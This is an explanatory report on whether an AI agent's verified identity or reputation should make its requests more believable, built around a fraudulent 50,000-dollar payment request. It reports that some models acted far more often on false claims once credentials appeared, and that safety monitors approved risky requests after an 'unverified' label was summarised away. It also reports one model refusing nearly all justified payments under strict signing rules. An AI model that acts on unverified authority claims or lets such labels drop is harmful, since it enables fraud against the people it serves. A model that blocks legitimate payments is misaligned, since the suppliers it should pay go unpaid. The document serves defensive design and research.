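# Trust in requesting AI agents: should an agent's reputation or verified identity change how far its requests are believed?

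## What is asked, claimed and trusted when one AI agent makes a request of another

An AI agent is a computer program in which a large language model, a system trained to continue text, chooses the next step. Ordinary software around the model gives it instructions, keeps a record of what has happened so far and connects it to tools such as a search engine, a database or a payment system. The model reads the record and writes either an answer or a call to one of the tools. The software runs any call, adds the result to the record and passes the record back to the model, which chooses again. *SoK* (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), a survey of research on agent security, describes an agent as keeping an internal state, perceiving its surroundings through inputs and tool results, forming intentions, and issuing actions that its host system permits or denies.

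Some of those inputs now come from other agents. An agent that buys office supplies may ask a second agent to pay the invoice, and one that answers customers may ask a records agent for a file. The agent that asks is the requesting agent, and the one that decides how to respond is the receiving agent. Each acts on the authority of a principal, which may be a person, an organisation or a service. Designers must decide whether the receiving agent should believe or obey a request more readily because it has verified who is asking, or because the requester has a good record. Agents that give no weight to reputation will keep stopping for checks that turn out to be unnecessary, but giving it a lot of weight lets anyone who deceives or takes over a well-regarded agent exploit its reputation.

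### How a message becomes an action

In *Intelligent AI Delegation*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) distinguish hierarchies, where an orchestrator agent splits a large task among sub-agents, from arrangements between peers, where agents have equal standing and may work for different people or firms whose aims they do not know. In their account, delegation in both cases transfers authority and responsibility along with the task. They also suspect that an agent may be reluctant to challenge or reject a request, whether from a person or another agent, because models tend to please and to follow instructions.

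Two open protocols carry much of this traffic. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) covers the link between an agent and its tools. A tool's provider publishes its name, a plain-language description and the arguments it takes, and the agent's software calls it with a short structured message. The sample call in the release note for the July 2026 version, Model Context Protocol (2026), names a tool, "search", and gives it one argument, "otters". The Model Context Protocol specification describes tools as "model-controlled", meaning that the language model can find and invoke them by itself, based on its reading of the context. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to deny a call.

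Developers download MCP's main software kits close to half a billion times a month, by the maintainers' count. This is a poor measure of how many agents are working, since one project can download the same kit many times. The release note also has a more useful figure from Austin Parker of honeycomb.io, a software-monitoring service, who reports that agents now make nearly 20% of the service's interactive queries each month.

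Google published the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 to handle requests between agents, including those built by different firms. In *A2A v1.0*, a guide for programmers, Ghumare (2026) counts more than 150 organisations that support the protocol and reduces it to four objects. An agent card is a file that gives an agent's identity, abilities, address and login method. A task is a unit of work with an identifier and a state, such as "working" or "completed". A message carries text, files or structured data, and an artifact is the task's output.

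The card describes the agent that takes on work. The requesting agent instead identifies itself through credentials that it attaches to every request under the A2A specification. The protocol also assumes that agents cannot access one another's memory, tools or plans. A receiving agent therefore sees a message and some credentials, but not how the requester came to make the request. This is a large part of why anyone would want to rely on the requester's identity or record.

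The A2A project's site gives the example of a customer who tells a repair shop's manager agent that her car is making a rattling noise. The manager agent asks for a video and assigns the job to a mechanic agent. The mechanic agent then uses MCP to call a diagnostic scanner, a database of repair manuals and a platform lift, which it raises by two metres. It finds that it needs a part and sends an A2A message to a supplier's agent to ask about stock, and an order may follow. The customer never mentioned a lift, but her complaint led to that tool call because a model read it and judged that the call would help.

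An MCP call names the tool it wants, but an A2A message has no field for the requested operation. The receiving agent has to infer it from free text such as "Restart payments-api in production," according to AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026), an article from a project that builds identity software for agents. The message does carry a role, but that role is "user" whether the request comes from an agent or a person.

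### Two requests to a payments agent

A constructed case will serve for the rest of the discussion. A company runs a procurement agent, which orders goods, and a payments agent, which can move money out of the company's bank account. The procurement agent sends two requests:

- (a) pay 50 dollars for supplies;
- (b) send 50,000 dollars to a supplier's new bank account.

Both messages carry the procurement agent's valid digital signature, which is evidence that they came from a holder of its key. The agent's last 98 requests were sound.

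Each request bundles together some facts, a claim to authority and a wanted action.

| | Request (a) | Request (b) |
|---|---|---|
| Facts it asserts | The company bought supplies and owes 50 dollars for them | The company owes a supplier 50,000 dollars, and the supplier has moved to a new bank account |
| Authority it claims | The procurement agent may have small bills paid | The procurement agent may have a bill of this size paid, and may change where a supplier's money goes |
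| Action it wants | A transfer of 50 dollars | A transfer of 50,000 dollars to an account the company has never paid before |

A request can rest on false facts, lack authority or call for an unwise action, and each of these can happen without the others. Suppose a fraudster has sent the procurement agent a forged letter about the supplier's new account. The agent has the right to request payment of the supplier's bills, but it passes on a false account number in good faith. Or suppose the supplier really has changed banks, but the company allows only its human finance staff to alter bank details. Then the facts are true, but the agent lacks the authority to request the change. Even when the facts and the authority are in order, the transfer could be a mistake, for instance because it would leave the company too little for Friday's wages.

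"Believing a request" is ambiguous for the same reason. It can mean accepting the facts, so that the payments agent records the new account number. It can mean accepting the authority, so that the payments agent treats the procurement agent as speaking for the company on this matter. Or it can mean doing as asked and sending the money. A careful clerk often does the first without the third, noting the new number as reported but phoning the supplier before paying anything into that account. Each also needs different evidence. The supplier can confirm its account, the company's rules determine who may change bank details, and the bank balance is relevant to whether to pay today. Someone who says that a well-known agent "should be believed" may mean any of these, and an argument for one may not apply to the others.

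Current protocols do little to separate what an agent asks for from what it claims. In an A2A message, both can arrive in one sentence of prose. AGNTCY sketches an extension in which the requester would fill in a structured field with the intended skill, action and object. The receiving agent would treat this declaration as untrusted input that could narrow what the requester was already allowed to do but never widen it. Nobody has registered such an extension yet, and it would cover only the action, leaving the asserted facts in the prose.

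The most similar scheme to this division in the research literature is from Shi and colleagues, who split an agent's working into belief, intention and permission. These are stages inside an agent rather than parts of a message, but they correspond fairly closely. The payments agent takes in a false account number as a belief, forms an intention to pay, and then pays if its permissions allow it. Shi and colleagues object that in present systems an agent's permissions stay fixed while the quality of its beliefs varies, so a deceived agent can do as much as a well-informed one.

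### Status, trust and entitlement

Verification means checking evidence, usually cryptographic, such as a signed credential, of who an agent is, who runs it or who delegated power to it. Reputation is a summary of an agent's recorded past behaviour, often reduced to a score. Together they make up requester status, which is what the receiving agent knows about the requester apart from the present request. In the payments case, requester status consists of a valid signature and 98 sound requests, and is the same for (a) and (b).

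Trust is the receiving agent's readiness to rely on a particular requester without further checks. The receiver weighs the requester's status as evidence when deciding how much to trust it, so two payments agents could look at the same signature and the same 98 requests and trust the procurement agent to different degrees. Some writers use the word differently. Shi and colleagues, for example, use it to mean a changing confidence in an agent's current state and in where its data came from, including a system's confidence in its own agent.

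Entitlement is narrower than either. It concerns whether this requester may ask for this action on this object. The procurement agent may be entitled to have supplies paid for but not to change a supplier's bank details, however honest it is. The Model Context Protocol specification gives the example of a shop whose server assigns each shopping basket an identifier, which the agent quotes when it wants to add something. The specification calls such an identifier "a name, not a capability", so where callers log in, the server should check on every call that the caller may use that basket. Ghumare makes the same point about A2A, where having a task's identifier should not by itself let someone read the task.

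Authorization is the act of granting an entitlement, and engineers also use the word for checking, at the moment of a request, that the entitlement exists. It is distinct from authentication, the part of verification that establishes who is asking. The A2A specification requires a server to authenticate every incoming request, but what the authenticated agent may then do is "implementation-specific", and each developer decides whether to consider the skill requested, the action attempted or the data involved. The protocol does let a receiving agent halt mid-task and ask for authorization, and if the client is itself an agent working for someone else, it can pass the question up the chain until a person answers. Halting does not itself grant permission, however, and as AGNTCY points out, A2A does not define what the permission covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. A payments agent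 can therefore comply fully with the protocol and still have no rule for request (b).

### Three dimensions of trust

*The Trust Paradox in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Xu, Qi and colleagues, 2025) divides trust between agents into three dimensions. Strength is how readily one agent accepts another's claims, scope is what information or actions the trust gives access to, and revocability is how fast the receiver can withdraw the permissions. According to the paper, existing systems often assume a basic level of trust between agents without modelling any of these dimensions.

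The strength of trust and its scope can vary independently. The payments agent might believe whatever the procurement agent reports about deliveries and invoices, and still let it trigger payments only up to 100 dollars and only to accounts already on file. This is strong trust of small scope, and it would let (a) through and hold back (b). It is more worrying when a receiver doubts everything an agent says but has given it full access to the company's account. People who talk loosely of "trusted agents" often confuse strength with scope, as if being right about invoices were a reason to be allowed to redirect them.

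Revocability matters once something has gone wrong. If a thief copies the procurement agent's key at noon and the payments agent accepts it until a nightly update, the thief can use it all afternoon. Tomašev and colleagues list reversibility among the features of a task that should govern how one delegates it, and give a financial trade and a deleted database as examples of irreversible actions. A transfer of 50,000 dollars to a stranger's account may well be irreversible too, so fast revocation protects later payments much better than one already sent.

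### Four candidate answers

How far should the valid signature and the 98 sound requests change what the payments agent does? If the procurement agent is entitled to have small bills paid, the candidate answers all allow paying the 50 dollars but differ over the 50,000.

Status might count fully, in which case the payments agent would make both payments on the signature and the record alone, as a manager stops checking the work of a colleague who has never let her down. Or it might count in part, so that good status removes some checks but not others. The payments agent could pay small bills from a proven requester at once and raise the limit as the record grows, but still telephone the supplier about a new account.

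A third possibility is that status should count only against the requester. A failed signature or a run of bad requests would justify refusal or extra checks, even when only 50 dollars is at stake, but good status would never remove a check. On this view, the 98 sound requests would not count in favor of (b).

The last answer is that status should not count at all. The decision would rest on entitlement and on the request itself, so a newcomer would be treated the same as an equally entitled agent with 98 sound requests behind it. The payments agent would still have to verify who is asking in order to look up what that agent may ask for, but a good reputation would earn no further trust. This answer is closely related to the security doctrine called zero trust, under which standing confidence in a requester never replaces a fresh check, though zero trust allows the results of those checks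 to affect the decision.

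## What verifying an agent proves and what it leaves open

Request (b), for 50,000 dollars to a supplier's new account, carries a valid signature. The signature alone shows that someone with access to a particular secret number used it to sign a particular text. The payments agent has to check further evidence to learn whose number it is, what the holder may ask for and when the holder signed. None of that evidence will show whether the supplier has changed banks.

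### Checking a signed request

The secret number is the procurement agent's private key. The agent's software computes the signature from the key and the message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature matches the message. If someone changes one digit of the account number on the way, the check fails. But a thief who copies the key can produce equally good signatures. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a review of identity schemes for agents, cites a survey in which 45.6% of organisations ran their agents on shared API keys, which are passwords for software, and only 21.9% treated agents as identities in their own right. When agents share a key, the receiver cannot tell which of them sent a request.

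The payments agent also needs a name to go with the key. SPIFFE, a standard for naming running programs, builds an identifier from the organisation's domain and a path for the program. An issuer then signs a credential stating that the public key belongs to that name. Before issuing one, SPIFFE's reference software inspects the program that wants it, including its user account and a fingerprint of its files, so another program on the same machine cannot get the procurement agent's credential just by asking for it. A2A's agent cards offer less assurance, as Otsuka and colleagues point out, because operators write their own cards and no third party vouches for the contents.

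Next comes the delegation chain, the record of who gave the procurement agent its power. Suppose the finance director lets the purchasing manager approve supplier bills up to 100,000 dollars, and the manager lets the procurement agent do so up to 60,000. *OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025), a proposed extension to a common login standard, sets out seven checks for such a chain:

1. The steps are in date order.
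2. The receiver trusts the issuer of every step.
3. Whoever receives power in one step is the one who grants it in the next.
4. No step grants more than the grantor held.
5. The request respects any limits attached to a step.
6. Any signatures on individual steps are valid.
7. The whole chain meets the receiver's own policy, such as a maximum length.

The fourth check ensures that when authority is delegated, each new grant carries only permissions that the previous grant carried. *Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (2026) writes this as scope(DGᵢ₊₁) ⊆ scope(DGᵢ), where DGᵢ is the i-th grant and its scope is the set of permissions it carries.

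Few receiving agents can run all these checks today. The existing OAuth token exchange standard can record who acts for whom in nested entries, but *HDP* (2026), a proposal for tracing delegation back to a person, notes that every exchange creates a new token and requires a reachable authorization server. Otsuka and colleagues found no production-ready standard that lets every service along a chain trace it back to the person at the start, and no shared vocabulary for comparing the permissions at each step. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports a formal result that one unverifiable agent in a chain undermines verification for every agent after it.

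An old message can still carry a valid signature and a sound chain. An attacker who recorded request (a) could resend it and have the 50 dollars paid twice. The payments agent therefore needs evidence that the request is new, usually a timestamp and a nonce, a number that the sender uses only once. It also has to check that the signature is bound to this one action. Anyone who captures a bearer token, the ordinary kind of access token, can use it. With a proof-of-possession token, the sender must create a new signature for each request, covering details such as the request's address, time and nonce. For a payment, the signature must also cover the amount and the account, or a relay between the two agents could change them without invalidating it.

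The last check is whether anyone has withdrawn the credential. Kroehl (2026), in *Trust Without Trusting*, describes a machine-readable authorization from the identity firm MolTrust that lists an agent's purpose, the addresses it may use, a limit per transaction, an expiry date and a place to check for revocation. It also has a field for the counterparty's minimum trust score, which is a matter of reputation. Many systems rely on short-lived certificates and stop renewing them when an agent loses its standing. But Budzyn, Brodzik and Szczepkowski explain in *Cryptographically Secure Agent-to-Agent Communication in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) that a receiver that wants revocation to take effect at once has to look up the agent's status during the check.

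### What "verified" can refer to

If request (b) passes every check, the payments agent knows who sent it and on whose authority. But "verified agent" can also refer to quite different findings.

One thing verification can test is whether the client is an agent at all. In *Proof-of-Agentness*, Xu and Li (2026) test whether a language model is taking part, to keep cheap scripts from flooding services meant for agents. Their software invents some facts, writes them into a report several hundred words long and asks a question about it. Eight language models answered 772 of 800 such questions correctly, or 96.5%, while two simple scripts answered 21 and 4 out of 100. Xu and Li acknowledge that a client can use a model to pass the test and then let a script do the rest. A fraudster's agent would pass too, so the result is useful for controlling traffic but barely helps the payments agent decide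 whether to pay.

Proving who runs an agent is a separate matter, and so is proving what the agent has been authorized to do. A large supplier's agent may have a valid certificate in the supplier's name but no authority to move this company's money. The procurement agent may have that authority under a credential that doesn't identify its software or its maker.

Attestation is evidence of which software is running. In hardware attestation, a processor runs the program in an isolated region, computes a fingerprint of the code and data loaded there, and signs a report with a key traceable to the chip's manufacturer. The receiver compares the fingerprint with an approved one. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the strength of this evidence depends on the hardware, an up-to-date list of approved fingerprints and trust in the manufacturer.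 An ordinary credential does not provide this evidence. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) points out that an agent can present a valid identifier and a correctly issued certificate while running a compromised model.

This matters most when an agent changes after someone has approved it. Budzyn and colleagues describe the "rug pull", in which an attacker supplies a useful agent, waits for others to trust it and then alters it in an update. The key and the name stay the same. An honest operator can cause a milder version of the problem by swapping in a new model, and the 98 sound requests would then be the record of a different system. One remedy is to approve a specific version by its fingerprint and refuse any other. *Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* (2026) applies this to an agent's parts. Before each run, its monitor compares the model, the tools and a fingerprint of the standing instructions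 with approved values, and refuses the run if any of them differ. The system is a simulation with unsigned checks, and it does not recheck agents that the request reaches later.

Attestation would not have caught the forged letter about the supplier's new account. The letter arrives by email as ordinary data after the software has loaded, and it doesn't change the model, tools or instructions. *Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes also attesting whether an agent's observed actions stay within the limits of its authorized job. This would expose a procurement agent that started reading personnel files. But copying an account number from a supplier's email into a payment request looks like a normal part of that agent's job.

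### A false claim with a valid signature

When the procurement agent copies the forged account number into request (b) and signs in good faith, every check described so far succeeds, provided the agent is authorized to have a bill of this size paid to an account it names. Nobody has stolen a key or altered a message. The signature shows that the agent made the statement, which will help any later investigation, but it is no evidence that the agent was in a position to know whether the account number was right. Stronger cryptography would only make it more certain who signed the request.

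Otsuka and colleagues describe the general limitation as authenticating the container and not the content. The payments agent needs evidence about the account from a source the forger does not control, such as a statement signed with a key the supplier registered years ago, or a phone call to a number already on file.

### The confused deputy

Suppose instead that the procurement agent may request payments only to accounts on file, while the payments agent can also update suppliers' bank details because the finance staff use it for that. If the payments agent responds to request (b) by registering the new account and then paying it, the fraudster has used a permission that neither he nor the procurement agent had. The payments agent has become a confused deputy, an honest agent that someone steers into using its own permissions for a party who lacks them.

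Norm Hardy named the problem in a 1988 paper, *The Confused Deputy*. His example was a compiler, a program that translates code, which had permission to write to a system directory because it kept usage statistics there. A user told it to write its debugging output to a file that happened to be the system's billing file. The user had no permission to write there, but the compiler did, so the operating system allowed it and the billing records were lost. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) explains the error as confusing the authority to act, which here came from the compiler, with the choice of what to act on, which came from the user.

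For agents that work through several steps, *Beyond Proof of Possession* (2026) makes the definition precise. A request starts with a set of permissions, C₀. If an agent further along uses a permission outside C₀ that it holds for other reasons, the authority for the action no longer comes from the request that caused it. *Five-Plane* proposes limiting an agent to the intersection of the permissions along the chain. The procurement agent may have bills paid to accounts on file, while the payments agent may pay any account and edit the list. Their intersection is payment to accounts on file, so request (b) falls outside it however well the requester has proved its identity.

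Much of the software for building agents leaves this check to developers. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, inspected the public code of three packages: LangChain with its companion LangGraph, LlamaIndex, and the payment company Stripe's Agent Toolkit. All three control which tools an agent can reach, which he calls capability gating. By default, none of them checks whether a call is allowed with the values the model has filled in. The software may confirm that an account number is correctly formatted text, but this doesn't rule out a fraudster's account.

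He then gave LangChain a fixed call to change a shop's payout account to an attacker's in a mock payment system, and the change went through. His own program, ScopeGate, refused the same call. ScopeGate is ordinary code with no language model. It allows a call only if a policy covers the tool, the account is on an approved list, the amount is a real number below a ceiling, and the call carries a label that prevents a repeat. It blocked all 48 hand-made attempts to get around it and all 29 unauthorized calls from an attacking model that was given the reason for each refusal. An earlier prototype had let through an amount with the special value "not a number".

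The test closest to request (b) used two cheap models, GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-4o-mini, as payment agents. When a message presented the attacker's account as a routine finance update, both models tried to send the money in all ten trials, and ScopeGate stopped every attempt. Mellafe Zuvic worked alone, with simulated payments and attacks largely of his own design, so the lack of successful attacks is weak evidence about what a determined attacker could do. The design also depends on the approved list being accurate. If the supplier has changed banks, ScopeGate will refuse the correct payment until someone updates the list. Mellafe Zuvic insists that no model's output may feed into that update, so somebody outside the chain of agents has to confirm the new account.

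### Who speaks, who authorizes and who acts

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, test how language models behave when claims and credentials do not match. They divide a system of agents into three structures. The communication structure determines which agents can pass messages to which. The authorization structure lists the groups of signers whose joint approval is enough for an action. The execution structure records who can ask a tool to act and whether the tool checks the approval first. An agent may therefore relay a claim it is not entitled to sign, or ask for a payment and be refused.

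The method runs each task in two worlds. For example, the company has approved the reimbursement for an expense claim in one world but not in the other. The agent reads the same message in both and never sees the approval record, so it cannot tell which world it is in. It can request the payment, take a safe step such as asking for confirmation, or do nothing. Any change in its behaviour when a credential appears therefore measures how far it relies on the credential.

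In the first of two studies on identity, which used 24 tasks, both models chose to act on more false claims when the claims came with authenticated delegation than when they were unsigned. The share rose by 33 to 42 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 5 and by 33 to 38 points for Nemotron 3 Super. Action on true claims rose by similar amounts. Because the difference between true and false stayed within about four points either way, the models relied on the claims more but were no better at telling which were true.

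The models could hardly have done better at telling true claims from false ones, because the study's design removed anything that would have let them. In ordinary use, a signature carries some information because it rules out false claims from impostors, so a receiver may be right to act more often on signed messages. The study shows that these models would pay considerably more often because of a credential, even when it had no connection with whether the claim was true. The payments agent is in the same position with request (b). The treatment also combined a verified identity with delegated authority, so the study cannot show which of them influenced the models.

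A later study of 60 tasks varied only the identity cue and granted no authority. It found no consistent rise in the percentage of false claims that models chose to act on. The table gives this percentage for each model.

| Cue shown with the claim | Claude Sonnet 5 | Nemotron 3 Super | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50.0 | 98.3 |
| Wording that asserts authority | 0 | 50.0 | 98.3 |
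| Verified identity | 0 | 0 | 98.3 |
| Out-of-date or out-of-scope identity | 0 | 0 | 46.7 |
| Formatting data with no bearing on authority | 0 | 83.3 | 95.0 |

Claude never acted and Llama nearly always did, so a verified identity could not have lowered Claude's rate of acting and could hardly have raised Llama's. Nemotron stopped acting when it saw a verified identity, whether the claim was true or false. But it also became much readier to act after seeing irrelevant formatting data, so its response to the identity label may have little to do with identity. Nobody should predict a model's response to an identity label without testing that model, or conclude from these results that such labels are harmless.

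Zhu and colleagues also compared what models request with what a tool then does. When they attached invalid proofs of approval to false claims, Llama still requested the action in 54.2% of cases, Nemotron in 52.1%, GPT-5.4 in 0.8% and Claude in none. The tool checked every proof with fixed code and carried out none of the actions. That result follows from the design, because the code rejects every invalid proof, but the comparison shows how much protection a receiver loses if it leaves the checking to the model. Models cannot see a defect in the cryptography, though they can notice an old date in the text, and three of the four became much more cautious when they saw a stale proof.

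The same gate lets through a false claim if the proof is valid. In a further test, run only with Llama, every false claim went through when the experimenters gave the attacker enough compromised signers to satisfy the signing rule, and none did when there were fewer. The experimenters had excluded Claude and Nemotron at the pilot stage because both models failed behavioral checks, and this selection may have removed more cautious models. The test is best read as showing that the mechanism works as described.

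### How many signers have to fail

Zhu and colleagues define the authority cut as the size of the smallest group of signers that can produce a valid proof of a false claim. For an action x, the cut is κ(x) = min |Q|, where Q ranges over the groups whose approval suffices for x. It is one if a single signature is enough and two if the rule requires any two of three signers.

Suppose an attacker has a 0.05 chance of compromising each signer. With one signer, the chance that the attacker can produce a valid false proof is 0.05. With two of three it is

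3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.00725,

which is about a seventh as large. The calculation requires the compromises to be independent. If all three keys sit on one server, a single break-in yields them all and the chance is 0.05 again. In an intermediate case, each signer's risk is still 0.05, but 0.01 of it comes from a shared break-in that takes every key. The chance of a false proof is then about 0.015, twice the independent figure.

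Signers can also endorse the same false claim without any theft. The authority cut assumes that honest signers never endorse unsupported false claims, but the procurement agent endorsed one after reading a forged email. Two more agents that read the same inbox, and perhaps run on the same model, would probably sign as well. A colleague who has phoned the supplier is a better second signer than either agent.

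Requiring extra signatures may also keep an agent from taking justified actions. In one study, when a rule required two of three signers, Claude went ahead with only 0.8% of the justified actions. A payments agent that behaved this way would leave suppliers unpaid.

### Claims that lose their "unverified" label

A careful procurement agent might write that the new account number comes from an email and that nobody has confirmed it. Every agent between the inbox and the bank has to pass that caveat on. When Zhu and colleagues varied the route a message took but kept its final wording fixed, none of their 27 comparisons showed a large effect. When the agents in between could rewrite the message, changing the route sometimes made a large difference. Under one signing rule, switching between two routes reduced how often GPT-5.4 completed actions based on false claims by 33 percentage points,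 but did not change Nemotron's rate.

*Silence Is Endorsement* (Hu, 2026) measures what happens when rewriting drops the caveat that a claim of authorization is unverified. Hu wrote 40 risky requests that would be legitimate only with real authorization, such as giving a contractor access to a company dashboard, and 16 safe ones. Each request went to safety monitors, models that approve or refuse another agent's proposed actions, in four versions: with no claim of authorization, with a claim marked unverified, with a bare statement that the action is authorized, and with that statement marked verified.

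Removing the "unverified" label and the name of the agent that made the claim raised approval of risky requests from 5% to 60% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 9% to 98% for Qwen2.5-14B. Approval also rose for two models that Hu accessed through their providers, from 6% to 98.5% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 48% to 99.5% for GPT-4o-mini. On these requests, the monitors treated the unlabeled claim almost exactly like a verified one. Some monitors were swayed even by claims labeled "unverified". Qwen2.5-3B approved 4% of the risky requests with no claim attached and 99% with a claim of authorization that carried the label.

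Most of these are small models, and several are old by 2026 standards, so the exact rates are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. The way the caveat disappears is more general, because shortening a text means leaving things out and a caveat is easy to omit. In tests with no attacker, Hu had several models summarise handoffs containing an unverified claim, and 10 to 13% of the summaries presented the authorization as fact. When models compressed the same kind of note for storage in an agent's memory, they did so in 36 to 90% of cases.

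He then joined the pieces into a chain, in which one model summarised the request, another compressed the summary for memory and a third decided. Approval of risky requests rose from 0–5% with the label intact to 57–81% after the chain. The monitors had also refused 47–100% of safe requests when they could see the label, but refused none after the chain, so losing the label made them less cautious about safe and risky requests alike.

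Attempts to fix this with more text had mixed results. A better summariser kept the cautionary words 98% of the time, yet monitors still approved 43 to 48% of the risky requests, often because the summary stated the authorization in its main clause and put the caveat at the end. An instruction to reject unverified authorization removed the effect in two models, made it worse in a third and led a fourth to refuse many legitimate requests. Labels that named the source worked less well than labels that stated whether anyone had checked. Qwen2.5-14B approved 87% of risky requests with the label "requester-reported", against 16% with "unverified".

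Hu recommends storing the verification status as structured data attached to the specific claim, where the monitor can read it, but has not built or tested such a system. In the payments case, the account number would carry a field recording that it came from an unconfirmed email, and ordinary code would hold any payment until a person changed the field. The software that reads the inbox should fill in the field, since a model that treats the email as reliable may mark the number as confirmed. The field is still needed when the procurement agent signs the request, because the signature covers only the final wording. If an earlier summary dropped the word "unconfirmed", the agent signs the version without it.

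## How reputation is computed, how it fades and how it is gamed

The payments agent also has the procurement agent's record of 98 sound requests and no bad ones. Most proposals turn a record like this into a score, which the receiving agent compares with a minimum before it acts. The score's usefulness depends on who counted the successes, how old they are and how easily someone could have produced them.

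### Counting successes and failures

The standard formula comes from *The Beta Reputation System* (2002) by Audun Jøsang and Roslan Ismail. After r successes and s failures, an agent's score is

(r + 1) / (r + s + 2).

A newcomer scores 0.5, and the procurement agent scores 0.99. The formula follows if each request from the agent has the same unknown chance p of being sound, independently of the others, and if every value of p from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any requests arrive. Given the evidence, the receiver's uncertainty about p is then a Beta distribution with parameters r + 1 and s + 1. The score is the mean of that distribution, which is also the probability that the next request will be sound.

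A single score doesn't show how much evidence it is based on. An agent with 98 successes and no failures scores 0.99, and so does an agent with 989 successes and 9 failures. For the first agent, there is still a 5% chance that the true success rate p is below 0.97, whereas the second agent's longer record almost rules that out.

For request (b), the assumption that p stays the same is doubtful. If the 98 earlier requests were all for small bills to accounts on file, they are weak evidence of how well the agent handles a letter announcing a new account. "Success" also usually means only that nobody has complained. If the payments agent sends the 50,000 dollars, the record will show another success until the real supplier asks about the missing payment, perhaps a month later.

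Tomašev and colleagues observe that tasks with easily checked results, such as mathematical proofs, need no trust in the agent doing them, while tasks with results that are hard to check need either a highly trusted agent or expensive oversight. Receivers therefore most need an agent's record for work that is hard to check, where failures are also most likely to go unrecorded. Tomašev and colleagues also call for trust calibration, meaning that trust in an agent should match its real abilities, but a score that counts unchecked work as success will tend to be too high.

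### Forgetting and heavier penalties

The basic formula reacts slowly. After 98 successes, it takes 99 failures to bring the score below one half. Jøsang and Ismail already let old evidence fade, and later versions also make each failure count for more than a success.

Nipu, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Trust-Gated Capability Control*, use a version with two running totals, a for good evidence and b for bad. Each new request changes them as follows:

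- on a success, a becomes γa + 1 and b becomes γb;
- on a failure, a becomes γa and b becomes γb + ω.

Trust is a/(a + b), where a is the weighted evidence from successes and b is the weighted evidence from failures. Each new request multiplies all earlier evidence by the forgetting factor γ, which lies between 0 and 1. The penalty ω, which is at least 1, multiplies the weight of each failure, so at ω = 3 one failure weighs as much as three successes. With γ = 0.95, a success from 20 requests ago has about a third of its original weight. As successes continue, a approaches a limit of 1/(1 − γ) = 20, so the 98 sound requests count for slightly less than 20 fresh ones.

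Suppose that an agent's requests are sound with a constant probability ρ. On average, a stops changing when a = γa + ρ, which gives a = ρ/(1 − γ). By the same reasoning, b settles at ω(1 − ρ)/(1 − γ). The factor 1 − γ cancels, and trust settles at

T* = ρ / (ρ + ω(1 − ρ)).

With ρ = 0.9 and ω = 3, the score settles at 0.9/1.2 = 0.75. The forgetting factor affects how fast the score moves but not that level.

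The result is no longer a probability. With ω = 3, an agent that is right 90% of the time settles at 0.75, and a company that demands a score of 0.9 is demanding an agent that is right about 96% of the time. Scores from different issuers are also hard to compare, because the same agent could get 0.75 from an issuer that uses ω = 3 and 0.9 from one that uses ω = 1.

### How fast trust falls

If the procurement agent has a long clean record, with a = 20 and b = 0, and every later request is a failure that somebody notices, its trust after n failures is x/(x + ω(1 − x)), where x = 0.95ⁿ.

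| Failures seen in a row | Trust at ω = 1 | Trust at ω = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| 6 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| 13 | 0.51 | 0.26 |
| 14 | 0.49 | 0.24 |

With the heavier penalty (ω = 3), the score falls below one half after 6 observed failures, compared with 14 without it. Recovery is much slower, as the agent then needs 40 sound requests in a row to get back to 0.9.

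Trust decay can limit how often someone repeats a fraud, but it has no effect on the first one, which takes only a single request. By the time the score drops from 1.00 to 0.86, the $50,000 is gone, and 0.86 may still be high enough for another attempt.

A company could raise the penalty until one failure is enough to turn an agent away. With γ = 0.95, this takes an ω of about 20, which brings the score down to 0.49 after the first failure. But an honest agent that is right 95% of the time would also settle at 0.49, so the company would turn away useful agents along with fraudulent ones. The penalty also starts only when someone sees the failure. If the procurement agent sends ten requests a day and suppliers take two weeks to complain, the payments agent will handle 140 more requests before the score moves.

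Nipu and colleagues tested their method only in a simulation of one agent, using random numbers for its successes and failures and no language model. They merged five scores for different aspects of the agent's conduct into one, and the agent would lose a permission if the merged score fell below 0.55. When one aspect suddenly became unreliable, this took 3.1 steps on average. The speed probably depended a good deal on where the cut-off was set. I calculate from expected values that the failing score would have dropped only from about 0.75 to 0.68 in three steps, so the merged score must already have been close to 0.55. An honest agent could therefore also have lost the permission after a little bad luck.

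### What should lower a score

The formula of Nipu and colleagues discounts old evidence only when a new request arrives, so if the procurement agent sends nothing for a year, its score doesn't change. Applying the forgetting factor without new evidence wouldn't change the score either, because it shrinks a and b by the same proportion and leaves their ratio the same.

Jøsang and Ismail's starting counts solve this. If the payments agent halves the weight of the evidence every month but leaves the 1 and the 2 in the formula unchanged, the score for 98 clean requests falls from 0.99 to 0.98 after one idle month, 0.72 after six and 0.51 after a year. The score approaches one half, where newcomers start. This seems right, because an old record is weaker evidence that the agent is good but doesn't suggest that it has become bad.

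Another worry about idle agents is that nobody may be watching them. A thief who takes over an account will probably lose it soon if the owner checks it daily, but could use a forgotten account for weeks. An agent that orders Christmas stock, however, is idle for most of the year and may still be reliable. Idleness is therefore a better reason to recheck an agent's identity than to lower the estimate of its competence.

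A change of model, owner or instructions matters more, because the old record then describes a different system or a different person's aims. Partly discounting that record lowers the score very little. If the payments agent keeps a tenth of its 98 successes after a change of model, its score is still 0.92. To bring the score down to 0.75, it can keep only two of them, which in practice means starting the record again. But operators who lose their standing with every update will put off updates, including the ones that fix security holes. Testing the new version on old requests with known answers could win back part of the record without putting any money at risk.

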